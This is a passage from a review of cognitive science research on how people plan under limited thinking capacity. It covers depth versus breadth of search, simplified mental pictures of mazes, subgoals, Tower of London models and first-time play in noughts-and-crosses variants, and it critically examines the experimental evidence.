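A person with a fixed number of looks must also decide whether to use them on a few long routes or many short ones. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning in large decision trees* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) derives the answer mathematically for a decision tree with unlimited depth and branching. Each situation has either a good or a bad payoff, and payoffs average zero, so the planner expects zero from any situation it hasn't looked at. The planner must choose where to use all its looks before seeing any results.

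If each step is equally likely to be good (+1) or bad (−1), a planner that can inspect only six steps does better on average by looking further ahead than by comparing six first steps. Among six first steps, at least one is good with probability 63/64, so the best is worth 0.97 on average. The planner could instead inspect two first steps and two continuations of each. For either first step, the better continuation is good with probability 3/4. Adding the first step's own value makes the route worth 2 with probability 3/8, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/8. The better of two such routes is worth 1.19 on average. Longer routes can accumulate more value, whereas the best first step is never worth more than 1, however many the planner inspects.

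Considering about two branches at each step was best in most conditions. Considering only one is useless because it leaves nothing to choose between. Considering many branches was best only when good outcomes were rare and the planner had few looks. A planner that always considered two branches lost about 40% at most, and only in those conditions, while one that always considered 20 lost that much or more across a wide range of conditions. Looking far ahead remains best when the discount factor γ is above 0.9, but with much heavier discounting, distant rewards count for so little that considering many branches is better.

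Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote tested no human participants, and they acknowledge that adding up rewards along the whole route favours looking far ahead. Their result still matters for which mistakes an observer should expect people to make. Unlike a depth-limited planner, a planner that looks far along two routes may find a distant prize and miss a closer one on a route it never considered.

### Can a cost of thinking explain anything?

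The main objection to these models is that researchers can't observe the cost of thinking, so they can choose whatever cost makes a person seem optimal. If the visitor at the fork doesn't look down the right-hand path when the left is worth 3 points, a researcher can conclude that looking would have cost more than 2.25 points, and if the visitor does look, that it cost less.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) set out the general method in *Resource-rational analysis*, which was published with commentaries and a reply. One commentator argued that, for most laboratory tasks, it isn't very hard to find some set of limits under which behaviour looks nearly rational. A good fit is therefore not evidence that people are rational, unless every limit in the model was fixed in advance. The commentator also pointed out that the truly optimal strategy depends on every environment a person and their ancestors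 have encountered, which nobody could describe.

Lieder and Griffiths accepted much of this. They replied that the method can't prove people resource-rational and was never meant to. They assume optimality to generate hypotheses about how people think, and they ask researchers to support any assumed limit with separate evidence. Other critics had pointed to everyday cases where people think too much or too little. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a way of thinking should be judged by its average performance over all the situations a person meets, so a few bad decisions don't count against it. That defence is consistent, but it makes the general claim that people are resource-rational almost impossible to refute.

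Particular models are easier to refute. For example, if every look costs the visitor the same, they can't turn down a look worth 2.25 points and then accept one worth 0.5, so a person who reliably did both would contradict the model whatever the value of λ. Callaway and colleagues used a cost of one point per click, which also let them count mistakes. They found that 45.0% of people's decisions about whether and where to click were not optimal, although their decisions achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value. Of the mistakes, 28.3% were stopping too early and only 6.3% were stopping too late.

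The objection partly applies here too. If a click also takes effort, its real cost is more than one point, and some of the people who stopped "too early" stopped at the right time. But a higher cost does not as easily explain the remaining 65.5% of mistakes, in which people clicked on one place when the optimal planner would have clicked on another. The 2022 team suggests that people prefer to search forward because imagining what comes next is easier than working out what could lead to a given place. This is plausible, but the team added the preference to the model after seeing that people had it, so the explanation needs a separate test.

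Measuring the cost for each person and checking whether it predicts something else can help show that it is more than a convenient adjustment. In *Measuring the Costs of Planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's costs. They found that a higher cost of considering future outcomes may go together with acting without planning and with present bias, a tendency to favour immediate rewards. If so, some people who seem impatient may find it hard to look ahead. In a later dissertation, Felso used several costs, including one for depth, and explained people's planning better than with simpler models. But each added cost gives the model another way to fit behaviour that would otherwise count against it.

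### Do clicks change how people plan?

The second objection is that requiring clicks may change the planning that the task is supposed to measure. Each revealed reward stays on the screen, so people don't have to remember it. A three-second wait makes each inspection slow and deliberate. Clicking also gives people new information, unlike thinking through a complete map. The experiments may therefore measure how people search for information more than how they think through a problem they can see.

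The 2022 team replies that researchers have long used a similar method to study simpler choices, and that the results agree with earlier evidence that people follow promising paths and stop after large losses. The team also points out that people preferred to search forward even though nothing in the task encouraged it, so they probably carried the preference over from ordinary planning. This is a good argument about the order of search, but it doesn't show that people would search as well if they had to remember everything themselves. The team accepts that this is unknown and describes the experiments as a baseline for planning without the limits of memory.

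Other methods don't rely on clicks. Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024), in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*, tracked people's gaze and again found elements of best-first search. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) used ordinary games and found that players spend longer on a move when more thought is more valuable. But chess players have a lot of practice, and thinking time indicates how much someone planned but not what they considered.

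Response times also show how people plan when actions have uncertain results, which the click experiments didn't test. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, made the outcome of a plan less predictable in three ways. In all three, people took less time over their first choice as randomness increased. This makes sense if planning takes effort, since a chance event can make a long plan useless. But people acted as if the world were deterministic, whereas an optimal planner would weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities. A penalty for each look doesn't by itself explain this simplification.

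### Simple rules without optimality

Researchers in the tradition of ecological rationality, which also builds on Simon's work, explain the same behaviour without assuming that it reflects the best possible trade-off between thinking and reward, even one produced by evolution. They look for simple rules that work well in particular environments. In their view, a person has a collection of such rules and uses one that suits the situation.

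The click experiments fit this reading fairly well. In each condition of the second experiment, one familiar search method came close to the optimum, and people searched in roughly that way. The preference for forward search could be a rule that serves people well in daily life, where they often can't know which places they will reach until they have thought through the earlier steps. Finding the optimal order of clicks is far harder than choosing a route. A web with only 17 places has more than four billion possible patterns of revealed rewards, and a computer has to work out the best click for each. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the effort of this calculation. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't perform it but follow a simple rule they got from evolution, experience or other people, and that the model describes what a good rule would achieve.

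That reply brings the two positions closer, but they still differ in what they can predict. A resource-rational model can predict how people will search a new environment from its rewards and the cost of a look. To predict this from a collection of rules, one has to know which rules people have and how they choose among them. The optimal model's success in seven of eight environments favours the resource-rational approach, although heuristic models with better stopping rules came close.

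Changing the stakes could help separate resource-rational planning from a simple rule. If every reward doubles and thinking takes the same effort, each look becomes twice as valuable, and a resource-rational planner should look more. Someone following a rule such as "search deeper until a solution appears" would search just as far as before. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, half of the grids gave double points, and people's planning depth followed the same pattern on both kinds. This fits a simple rule, but it is weak evidence against the resource-rational account, because planning deeper than a grid required would have gained people little.

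## Planning with a simplified picture of the task

The planners described so far save effort by searching only part of the real task's tree. A person may instead search thoroughly through a version of the task that leaves things out. The visitor at the entrance of the maze might trace a route all the way to the prize and still walk into a dead end because they overlooked a wall that was on the map.

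Most research on planning treats a person's picture of the task as fixed and studies how they search it for a plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) proposed that people also choose the picture, and that a well-chosen one makes the search easier.

### What a simplified picture is worth

Ho and colleagues call the picture a construal and define its value as

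value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here c is the set of details in the picture, and π_c is the best plan for the task as pictured. U(π_c) is the reward from following that plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of details, which represents the effort of keeping them in mind. A person can therefore plan perfectly for the pictured task and still do badly in the real one. In the researchers' example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across a living room, leaves the couch out of the plan and stumbles over it.

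Suppose a map shows two corridors from the entrance to a prize, and visitors can turn back at any point. The right-hand corridor takes ten steps. The left-hand corridor would take six, but wall X blocks it after four. Wall Y blocks a side passage that leads away from the prize. Visitors lose one point for each step they take and one for each wall they keep in mind.

| Walls in the picture | Steps walked | Cost of the picture | Value |
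|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | −18 |
| Y only | 18 | 1 | −19 |
| X only | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| X and Y | 10 | 2 | −12 |

The visitor can safely leave out Y because no sensible plan uses the side passage. But a visitor who leaves out X walks four steps into a dead end and four steps back before starting the ten-step walk. The best picture therefore contains only X, even though the best route never goes near it.

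In the table, visitors are assumed to correct their picture when they reach the wall. In the basic version of the formula, they never correct it, so a visitor who left out X would keep walking into X. Ho and colleagues also tested a version in which people revise the picture as they go.

### Which obstacles people notice

In the experiments, people moved a dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. Every maze had the same black walls in the middle and a new arrangement of blue obstacles, all visible. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible pictures. A computer calculated the value of each picture, and the model used these values to give every obstacle a probability of being in a person's picture. The model identifies good pictures but doesn't explain how people find them.

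In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated twelve mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles for which the model predicted greater awareness. The model also predicted ratings when the obstacles vanished at the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route beforehand.

People also notice obstacles they pass. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from a person's route explained the ratings better than the model did. Removing distance from the statistical analysis worsened the fit by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for removing the model's predictions. A second set of four mazes separated the two explanations by including obstacles like wall X, which lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. After each maze, some participants saw two obstacles and were asked which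 one had been in it. This time, removing the model's predictions worsened the fit by 112 points, and removing any rival predictor worsened it by at most 6. The rivals included two methods of searching through possible moves, which tend to predict that people will be most aware of obstacles near the start.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether people would remember the same obstacles without planning. One control group looked at the maze patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear. Another followed a marked route that an earlier participant had chosen. The model still helped to explain the planners' answers after the researchers controlled for both groups' answers. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people were more likely to uncover the ones the model predicted they would consider.

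### Adding obstacles only when they matter

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out a paradox in choosing the best simplified picture before planning. To find out exactly how much a wall matters, a person has to consider a plan that takes every wall into account, which is more work than putting all the walls in the picture to begin with.

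In the "just-in-time" model, people add to their simplified picture of the task as they plan. The picture starts with only the dot, the goal and the central walls. The person imagines following a route and, before each imagined step, checks the display for an obstacle in the next square. If there is one, they add it and plan again from that point. They may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

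The two models make different predictions for a maze in which both corridors seem to take ten steps but wall X blocks the left one. If visitors left X out of their picture, half would go left and walk 18 steps, so the average would be 14. Including X carries a one-point penalty but saves four steps on average, so the best fixed picture always includes it. Under the just-in-time model, only visitors who happen to imagine the left corridor first add X. The others imagine the right corridor, meet no obstacle and set off. If everyone finishes checking before moving, they all walk ten steps, and only half of them have thought about X.

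Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from the earlier maze experiments. For memory of obstacles in the second set of mazes, their model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the model of Ho and colleagues. The two models' predictions correlated with each other at 0.95, so these data barely distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' model had a larger advantage in predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in the first set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the second. But the mouse task suits a step-by-step account, because people can't dismiss a hidden obstacle as irrelevant before uncovering it.

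The sharpest test used a task in which people made predictions but did not choose a route. Chen and colleagues asked 50 people to predict which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but these did not affect which bucket it landed in. It had about an even chance of hitting others, and hitting one of those would change the bucket. A person with the most useful picture of the task would represent the second kind more strongly, while a person who adds obstacles just in time, during simulation, would more often represent the first. People's memory fit the just-in-time model, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with recall. The correlation for the most-useful-picture model was −0.65.

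This is good evidence that people remember what they imagine the ball touching. It is weaker evidence about mazes, where people choose the route and have more reason to look for the one wall that would change their choice. In both tasks, everything stayed still and in view, so people could check the scene with little effort. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a familiar town, people may recall useful landmarks before they imagine any route.

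### Do reports reveal the picture people used?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people's awareness ratings after the maze are an indirect measure of memory, which is itself an indirect measure of the simplified picture they planned with. People may remember a wall that played no part in their plan, or forget one that did.

The different measures agree with one another. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, compared separate groups of people who had seen the same mazes. The obstacles that one group reported noticing were largely those that another group remembered correctly (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76). The ratings therefore reflect more than the way the question was asked. But attention could produce this agreement even if some of the obstacles people noticed never affected their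 plans.

People reported more awareness of an obstacle when they had also noticed its nearest neighbours, whether or not the obstacle mattered for the route. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues added this pattern to the model of Ho and colleagues by averaging each obstacle's predicted importance with that of its neighbours within three squares. The new version fitted the reports better in all three of their datasets, although it did not improve the fit in mazes where the relevant obstacles were all on one side.

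They also found that people solved mazes faster on trials where their reports departed further from the original model. We would expect the opposite if the model describes the most useful picture of the maze and the reports reveal the picture people are using. The researchers suggest that other features of a maze, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both speed and reports. People also solved 95% of the mazes quickly and with little deviation from the best path, so any harm from using a bad picture would be hard to detect in their performance.

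A route that makes sense only if the person's picture of the task leaves out a detail is better evidence of simplification. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people could choose between simplified pictures of a task. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho describes mazes made of notched blocks. At first the notches were of little use, and people tended to ignore them. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people often kept treating the blocks as solid and walked around them. A model with separate penalties for representing details and for switching pictures accounted for people's good and bad choices and their reaction times. The reaction times are useful additional evidence because a habit of walking around blocks could produce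 similar detours.

### Merging places and setting subgoals

Treating a notched block as solid merges several places into one. People do the same when they think of a building as a single obstacle instead of a network of rooms and hallways. Merging can greatly reduce the search. If a visitor divides a maze into blocks of two squares by two, a ten-step route may become a five-step one, and with four options at each step, the number of paths falls from about a million to 1,024. The risk is that the simplified map leaves out a wall inside a block. People may also reuse one part of a map for another. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) treats a structured maze as a set of repeated fragments and shows a participant searching such a maze one unit at a time.

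People can also simplify a task by breaking it up with subgoals. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has to get from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make. They know the way to the café where they stop every morning, so they plan to go there first and work out the rest from the café. With three options at each step, a search for a direct eight-step route covers 3⁸, or 6,561, paths. If the café is five steps from work and five from the post office, two separate searches cover only 3⁵ + 3⁵, or 486. The route through the café is two steps longer, but the person may accept that because it takes much less planning.

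Correa and colleagues express this trade-off as

R(s,z) = −(steps from s to z) − (time spent finding the way)

V(s) = max over z of [R(s,z) + V(z)]

where s is the present place and z is either a subgoal or the final goal. V(z) is the value of continuing from z, and it is zero at the final goal. A person uses the same subgoals for many trips, so the best set is the one with the highest average V over all the trips they might make. The benefit also depends on how they search. A subgoal halfway along helps someone who searches systematically, but it makes things worse for someone who wanders at random, because they might have reached the goal without passing through it.

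To see which subgoals people choose, the researchers had 806 people each learn one of 30 networks of eight places. The screen showed the places in a circle in random order, so distances on the screen gave no clue to which places were connected. After 60 trips, people answered questions such as which place they would visit on the way from A to B. Among the theories that derive the best subgoals from some principle, the one based on how much searching a plan takes predicted their answers best. A simpler measure, which counts how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, did better still. The only door between two wings of a building, for example, would score highly. The theory and the measure make similar predictions, and people might use something like the measure as a shortcut. But even calculating the measure requires finding the shortest route between every pair of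 places, which Correa and colleagues doubt that people do.

The link between these answers and people's actual routes was weak. When several shortest routes existed, people had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time. Choosing randomly among those routes would have given 70.5%. The questions came minutes after the trips, which probably weakened the link. The instructions also told people that subgoals might be helpful, so the study is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they set them unprompted. After 60 trips, the networks were also no longer new to the participants. A related model in *Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (He, Correa and colleagues, 2023) correctly predicted how most participants in an online experiment navigated mazes.

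### How a simplified picture differs from a short search

Leaving a wall out of the picture and planning only a few steps ahead can lead to the same first wrong turn. Suppose two visitors go left in the maze where wall X closes the shorter corridor. The first left X out of the picture and discovers it only after four steps, so the detour wastes eight steps there and back. The second has X in the picture but looks just three steps ahead. After two steps, the wall comes within range of that search, and the visitor can turn back having wasted four.

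Moving the wall would also distinguish the two visitors. If X closed the corridor after two steps, the second visitor's three-step search from the entrance would reach it and they would go right, while the first would still go left. Painting X bright red on the map might help the first visitor, but it wouldn't make the second look any further ahead. A person can have both limits, looking only a few steps ahead in a picture that leaves things out.

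*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the model of Ho and colleagues to address the problem of inferring from behaviour what someone failed to attend to.

Subgoals affect people's routes differently from a short search. Someone who uses a café as a subgoal will tend to pass it on the way to the post office, the library and the station, even when a shorter route exists. A short search alone would not explain why they keep returning to the café, but a liking for coffee would. An observer who saw only the routes could therefore easily mistake the subgoal for a preference.

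## Lookahead or simple rules in unfamiliar mazes and puzzles

Someone in a new maze may just walk to whatever is nearest, without searching ahead even in a simplified mental picture of the maze. An observer could easily confuse this with looking a short way ahead, because in both cases the person neglects what comes later. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two using mazes with a hidden exit and a puzzle called the Tower of London, and the results partly disagree.

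### One-step rules for a partly hidden maze

In the mazes of Kryven and colleagues, players see the walls and corridors from the start, but black tiles cover the rooms. The exit is equally likely to be under any black tile. When a room comes into a player's line of sight, all its tiles become visible at once. Players try to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. They practise moving around and have to pass a quiz on the rules, but the layout of each maze is new to them.

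The researchers tested three rules that a person could follow without planning ahead:

- Go to the room that takes the fewest steps to see into.
- Open the room with the most black tiles.
- Weigh the two, by choosing the room with the lowest value of k × steps − (1 − k) × tiles, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the person cares about distance.

None of these rules considers which rooms will be close by afterwards. A planner does, by working out the expected number of steps to the exit:

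C(room) = s + p·e + (1 − p)·C(next)

Here s is the number of steps to a spot where the player can see into the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the average number of further steps to the exit if it is. C(next) is the expected cost of the best room to try next if the exit isn't there. The discounted version multiplies the last term by γ to approximate a limited planning horizon. For every model, Kryven and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula to turn costs into probabilities of choosing each room.

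Suppose a maze has a small room with two tiles, two steps away, and a large room with eight tiles, four steps away in the other direction. The rooms are six steps apart. The exit is in the small room with probability 0.2 and in the large one with probability 0.8. Once the room containing the exit is open, reaching the exit takes one more step on average in the small room and two in the large one. Starting with the small room takes 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.6 steps on average, and starting with the large one takes 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 7. The large room is the better first choice, but a planner with γ = 0.5 goes to the small one.

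In a second maze, the rooms to the left and right each have four tiles and are three steps away. A third four-tile room lies two steps beyond the right-hand room. Whichever room is opened, the exit is then one more step away on average.

| Method | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest room | Small | No preference |
| Largest room | Large | No preference |
| Weighing the two, k = 0.9 | Small | No preference |
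| Full expected cost | Large (7.0 against 8.6) | Right (8.0 against 8.7) |
| Discounted at 0.5 | Small (5.4 against 6.3) | Right (4.9 against 5.8) |

The first maze can't distinguish the discounted planner from someone who weighs distance and size. It has only two rooms, so the first choice settles the second and leaves little to plan. In the second maze, only someone who thinks past the first room has a reason to go right.

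### Two-room mazes

The first experiment used 40 mazes, of which 27 had two rooms and the rest had three or four. The analysis covers 116 people, who made about 51 choices each. Kryven and colleagues scored each model by its log-likelihood on choices left out of the fitting. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices the person made, so it is higher when the model gave those choices higher probabilities.

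The discounted planner beat the full expected-cost planner by 764 points, but it beat the best one-step rule by only 47. That rule weighed distance against size and allowed for people estimating the number of tiles at a glance. Over nearly 6,000 choices, a gap of 47 points is very small. If the rule gave a choice a probability of 60%, the discounted planner would typically give it about 60.5%. If the full expected-cost planner gave a choice 60%, the discounted planner would typically give it about 68%.

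Both margins depend on which mazes were used. In pilot tests, people chose the closer room more often than the expected-cost planner did. The researchers therefore designed the two-room mazes so that the larger room was further away but at least as good a choice. This design brings out people's departures from the best plan, so the 764-point figure is weak evidence of how well people search mazes in general. It also made it hard to tell a discounted planner from someone who simply prefers near rooms.

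One maze in this experiment separated the discounted planner from all the other models. It had two six-tile rooms, each five steps away. One was triangular and compact, so the exit would be at most two steps away once the room was open. The other was long, and the exit could be six steps away. The maze appeared twice, once rotated, and 71% and 68% of people looked in the triangular room first.

The full expected-cost planner has no preference here. Each room is equally likely to contain the exit, so the average walk inside each room enters the total with a weight of one half, whichever room comes first. Discounting reduces the weight of the second room. The long room then costs more than the triangular one by

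½ × (1 − γ) × (average walk in the long room − average walk in the triangular room)

which is above zero whenever γ is below one. A discounted planner therefore leaves the long walk for later.

Kryven and colleagues count this as evidence for a limited planning horizon. It is evidence against the full planner and the three rules listed above, but it doesn't show that people looked past the first room. At γ = 0 the discounted formula reduces to s + p·e, a one-step rule. Someone who follows this rule also picks the triangular room, and only has to notice that the exit would be closer if it were there.

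### Mazes where one-step rules cannot decide

The second experiment was a fairer test of whether people plan. The 23 new mazes had four to ten rooms each, and at the start of each maze, every direction led to a room of the same size after the same number of steps. The one-step rules therefore gave no reason to prefer any direction, as in the second maze of the table. If the 100 people in the analysis had followed only these rules, they would have made their first choices at random. The directions did differ, however, in which rooms became easy to reach afterwards.

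Their first choices did follow the planners' predictions. The best planner beat the best rule by 262 points, which would typically raise a probability of 60% to about 62%. The gain per choice is still modest, but nearly five times that in the first experiment.

The design excludes the three listed rules for the first move, but not every rule that works without looking ahead. A person who headed for the side of the maze with more black tiles might often have made the same choice as a planner. Kryven and colleagues accept that people could use more sophisticated rules, such as ones based on symmetry, but think these would make the planning problem smaller rather than replace planning. The experiment also provides little evidence about how far ahead people looked. In the second maze of the table, thinking one room past the first is enough.

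The best planner in this experiment did not discount. It distorted probabilities instead, replacing each probability p in the cost formula with

π(p) = exp(−|ln p|ʷ)

When w is below one, this makes small probabilities look larger and large ones look smaller. Economists use the same function to describe how people judge gambles. The average w in this experiment was 0.35. At that value, a 10% chance of finding the exit in the next room is treated as 26%, and the 90% chance of having to keep searching is treated as 63%. Later costs therefore count for about 70% of their proper weight, much as they would under discounting.

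Kryven and colleagues say that the best-fitting models all include a discount rate, but the best-fitting planning model in the second experiment had none, which weakens one of the arguments for a limited horizon. They also accept that discounting and distorted probabilities can explain many of the same choices. People may look ahead through the whole maze but misjudge the odds, or they may neglect the later rooms even though they judge the odds well.

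### Pauses and differences between people

Someone who plans several moves at the start should pause before the first move and then act quickly, while someone who follows a one-step rule has to make a new decision at every junction. In the second experiment, people whose choices suggested less discounting did take longer over the first move and less time over later ones. Compared with an equally consistent person with γ = 0, a person with γ = 1 would take about 0.53 seconds longer over the first move and about 0.13 seconds less over each later decision.

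The pattern fits planning, but the analysis overstates its certainty by treating about 2,300 first moves as independent observations, when they came from 100 people with one estimate of γ each. A careful person might also pause longer and choose better without looking further ahead.

Kryven and colleagues also compared the best planner with the best rule for each person. They found that people differed in how they planned, and did not pick a single best model. They suggest that the same person may switch between several strategies. Group totals can hide this variation. In the first experiment, 47 points over 116 people is 0.4 points each, which favours planning by only about 1.5 to 1 for an average person. In the second experiment, the average is 2.6 points, or about 14 to 1. An observer watching one person in the two-room mazes usually couldn't tell whether that person planned.

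### The Tower of London as a test of lookahead

The Tower of London, which the psychologist Tim Shallice described in 1982, is a puzzle with no hidden information. Three coloured balls sit on three pegs, which have room for one, two and three balls. Players move one ball at a time, always from the top of a peg, until the balls match a target arrangement, and usually have to do so in as few moves as possible. Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009), in *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, count only 36 arrangements, each with two to four legal moves.

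The obvious one-step rule is to make the move that brings the balls closest to the target. Unterrainer and Owen (2006), in *Planning and problem solving*, call this difference reduction and point out that it fails when a ball has to leave its final position temporarily. Suppose red sits on green on the tall peg, and blue is on the short peg. In the target, red sits on blue on the tall peg, and green is alone on the middle peg. Red is already in the right place, but green can't move until red does. A player who refuses to increase the number of misplaced balls can only move blue, forever. The shortest solution takes six moves, and it takes at least five to get two balls in place at once.

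Researchers have usually attributed such failures to limited planning depth. Kryven and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took more moves beyond the minimum when a puzzle required deeper planning. Phillips (2001) found in *Mental planning and the Tower of London task* that most people could accurately plan two subgoals ahead, but not three.

Zhang, Lipovetzky and Kemp (2023), in *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task*, tested this explanation against people's first moves. Their 239 participants each solved 39 puzzles from a set of 117. The lookahead planners searched a fixed number of moves ahead, from one to seven, and judged the resulting positions by counting misplaced balls. An adaptive planner searched until one first move led the next best by more than a set threshold. Other planners searched until they found a complete solution.

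The adaptive planner predicted first moves best. The second-best model looked four moves ahead for people told to plan the whole solution first, and three moves ahead for people not given this instruction. A model that looked only one move ahead, which amounts to difference reduction, predicted first moves less well. A model that searched for a complete solution also did worse, even in the group told to find one.

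People who received the instruction chose a best first move 62% of the time, compared with 46% in the other group. They also took about 11 seconds longer over that move and needed 1.16 fewer moves. Phillips had found that a similar instruction made people think longer without solving the puzzles more efficiently. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues also told the instructed group after each puzzle whether their solution was the shortest. The other group only had to solve the puzzle, so they may have made some of their extra moves because they didn't mind a longer solution. A simple feature of the starting position that determines how many first moves are possible explained that group's thinking times better than any of the planners did.

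In *Modeling Human Sequential Decision-Making in the Tower of London*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same data but let planning depth vary. They estimated depth from each person's tendency and each puzzle's structure, and used pauses to judge when people were making a new plan. Their model predicted 70% of people's actions, while always taking the shortest route would have matched 54%. Average depths were mostly between eight and ten steps, or four to five moves, because picking up a ball and putting it down counted as separate steps. Depth varied more between puzzles than between people, so a single depth per person would describe their planning poorly.

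Solution times suggest newcomers may begin by searching and then stop. Fimbel and colleagues gave 30 young adults, all new to the puzzle, 35 problems that needed from two to eight moves. Up to five moves, solution times rose exponentially, as they would for a computer that searches systematically with little memory. Such a search takes about 32 times as many steps for eight moves as for five, but people's times did not rise significantly over that range. Fimbel and colleagues think people had learned more efficient strategies. The harder problems always came later, so the effects of practice and difficulty are hard to separate.

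### A model without a plan

Migacev, Mengers and colleagues asked whether a model that never looks ahead could explain which puzzles people find hard (*No Plan, Yet Human*, 2026). They used a system that Mengers and Brock had developed to control robots (*No Plan but Everything Under Control*, 2025).

The model calculates how much each possible move would reduce the difference between the current position and the target, either directly or by removing an obstacle to another useful move. In the puzzle above, green has to go to the middle peg but can't move because red is on top, so the calculation favours moving red. The model makes the move with the strongest effect, then recalculates from the new position. It works back from the target through the current obstacles and never simulates a later position. The effect weakens as the chain of obstacles gets longer, so puzzles that need many preparatory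 moves are harder for the model.

This method is far more capable than difference reduction. Mengers and Brock tested it on 130 puzzles in which blocks had to be restacked one at a time, and it solved all of them, including some that needed at least 35 steps. So a person who completes a long task may not have planned it. The method works less well when progress on one subgoal undoes another. Mengers and Brock noted that people with Parkinson's disease have a similar weakness.

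McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008), in *Planning in Parkinson's disease*, gave the Tower of London to 30 people with Parkinson's and 30 healthy people. In some puzzles the target was a single stack, which makes the order clear because the bottom ball has to go in first. In others the balls were spread over two or three pegs, which makes the order less clear. The patients did worse when the order was less clear, but the healthy people did not. Puzzles that needed more preparatory moves before the first ball could reach its place were harder for both groups to the same degree, so the patients' particular difficulty was with the order of subgoals rather than with greater depth.

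Migacev and colleagues used existing results on 24 puzzles from 155 healthy people, 51 people with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. For each group, they ranked the puzzles by how many people solved them, and again by how many extra moves people took. They compared each ranking with the number of extra moves the model took, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of puzzle pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. They set the model's two adjustable numbers using 22 puzzles, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for 120 different pairs.

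The main rival model ran a full search from both the start and the target until the two searches met. It predicted that puzzles would be harder if the search had to visit more positions. The model without a plan ranked the puzzles by difficulty better than this search did for all three patient groups, and its advantage over the rival predictors was statistically significant for Parkinson's disease and stroke. For healthy people, the search did as well or better. Migacev and colleagues conclude that people with reduced planning capacity may rely more on reacting to the current position.

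The result is limited evidence against short lookahead, because the reactive model was compared with a full search. Zhang and colleagues had already found that planners that look three or four moves ahead predict people's first moves better than full searches do. A short-lookahead planner might have ranked the puzzles for the patients at least as well as the reactive model did.

The reactive model also had two advantages over the search. Its designers made it deal with the lowest positions on the pegs first, which gave it part of the order a planner would have to work out. They also tuned it to human results, while the search had nothing to tune, although testing on separate puzzles reduces that advantage. The model predicts which puzzles are hard, which is a much looser test than predicting each move people make. Its difficulty rankings were unreliable among the hardest puzzles, where subgoals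 are most likely to conflict. Migacev and colleagues accept that they need to test the model on other data, and that healthy people probably combine planning with reacting.

### What "falling back on heuristics" can mean

The claim that people fall back on heuristics when a problem is hard could mean that they stop looking ahead, or that they look ahead and use a heuristic to judge the positions they reach. The second maze experiment is evidence against the first reading for the simplest rules, such as going to the nearest room. Zhang and colleagues' best planner fits the second reading, because it counts misplaced balls to judge the positions at the end of its search. Mengers and Brock's system doesn't search, but it takes account of obstacles that a person following a nearest-room rule would ignore.

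These possibilities lead to different behaviour when the task changes. Moving the third room in the second maze from the right to the left will make a person who looks one room further switch direction, but a person who goes to the nearest room will still have no preference. In a puzzle where placing one ball blocks another, a person who looks far enough ahead avoids the setback, while one who only reacts to obstacles has to undo the move.

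The task also affects how much people look ahead. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a one-step strategy best explained how people played twenty questions, and other research in which people planned at least three steps ahead in a farming game. The gem puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* encouraged planning by penalising delay. A visitor who can walk back from a wrong turn without penalty has much less reason to plan first, so evidence from these puzzles may overstate how much people plan in an ordinary new place.

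For unfamiliar mazes, short lookahead is currently better supported than one-step rules. The evidence is less clear for the Tower of London, since neither Migacev and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared short lookahead with the reactive model. Testing both on the same people's moves, especially in puzzles with conflicting subgoals, would be the most direct way to choose between them.

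## First-time play in new games, and what practice changes

A two-player game is harder to plan than a maze or a Tower of London puzzle, because the player has to guess how the opponent will reply at each step. On an empty seven-by-seven board, the first player has 49 possible moves. Adding the opponent's reply gives 2,352 sequences, and adding one more move gives 110,544. Collins and colleagues used their 121 variants of noughts and crosses to study how people handle this difficulty in their first game.

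### A model of a first-time player

Their model considers every legal move but looks only at the board immediately after it. Each move gets a score with three parts:

score = 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ + 2¹⁻ᵈ

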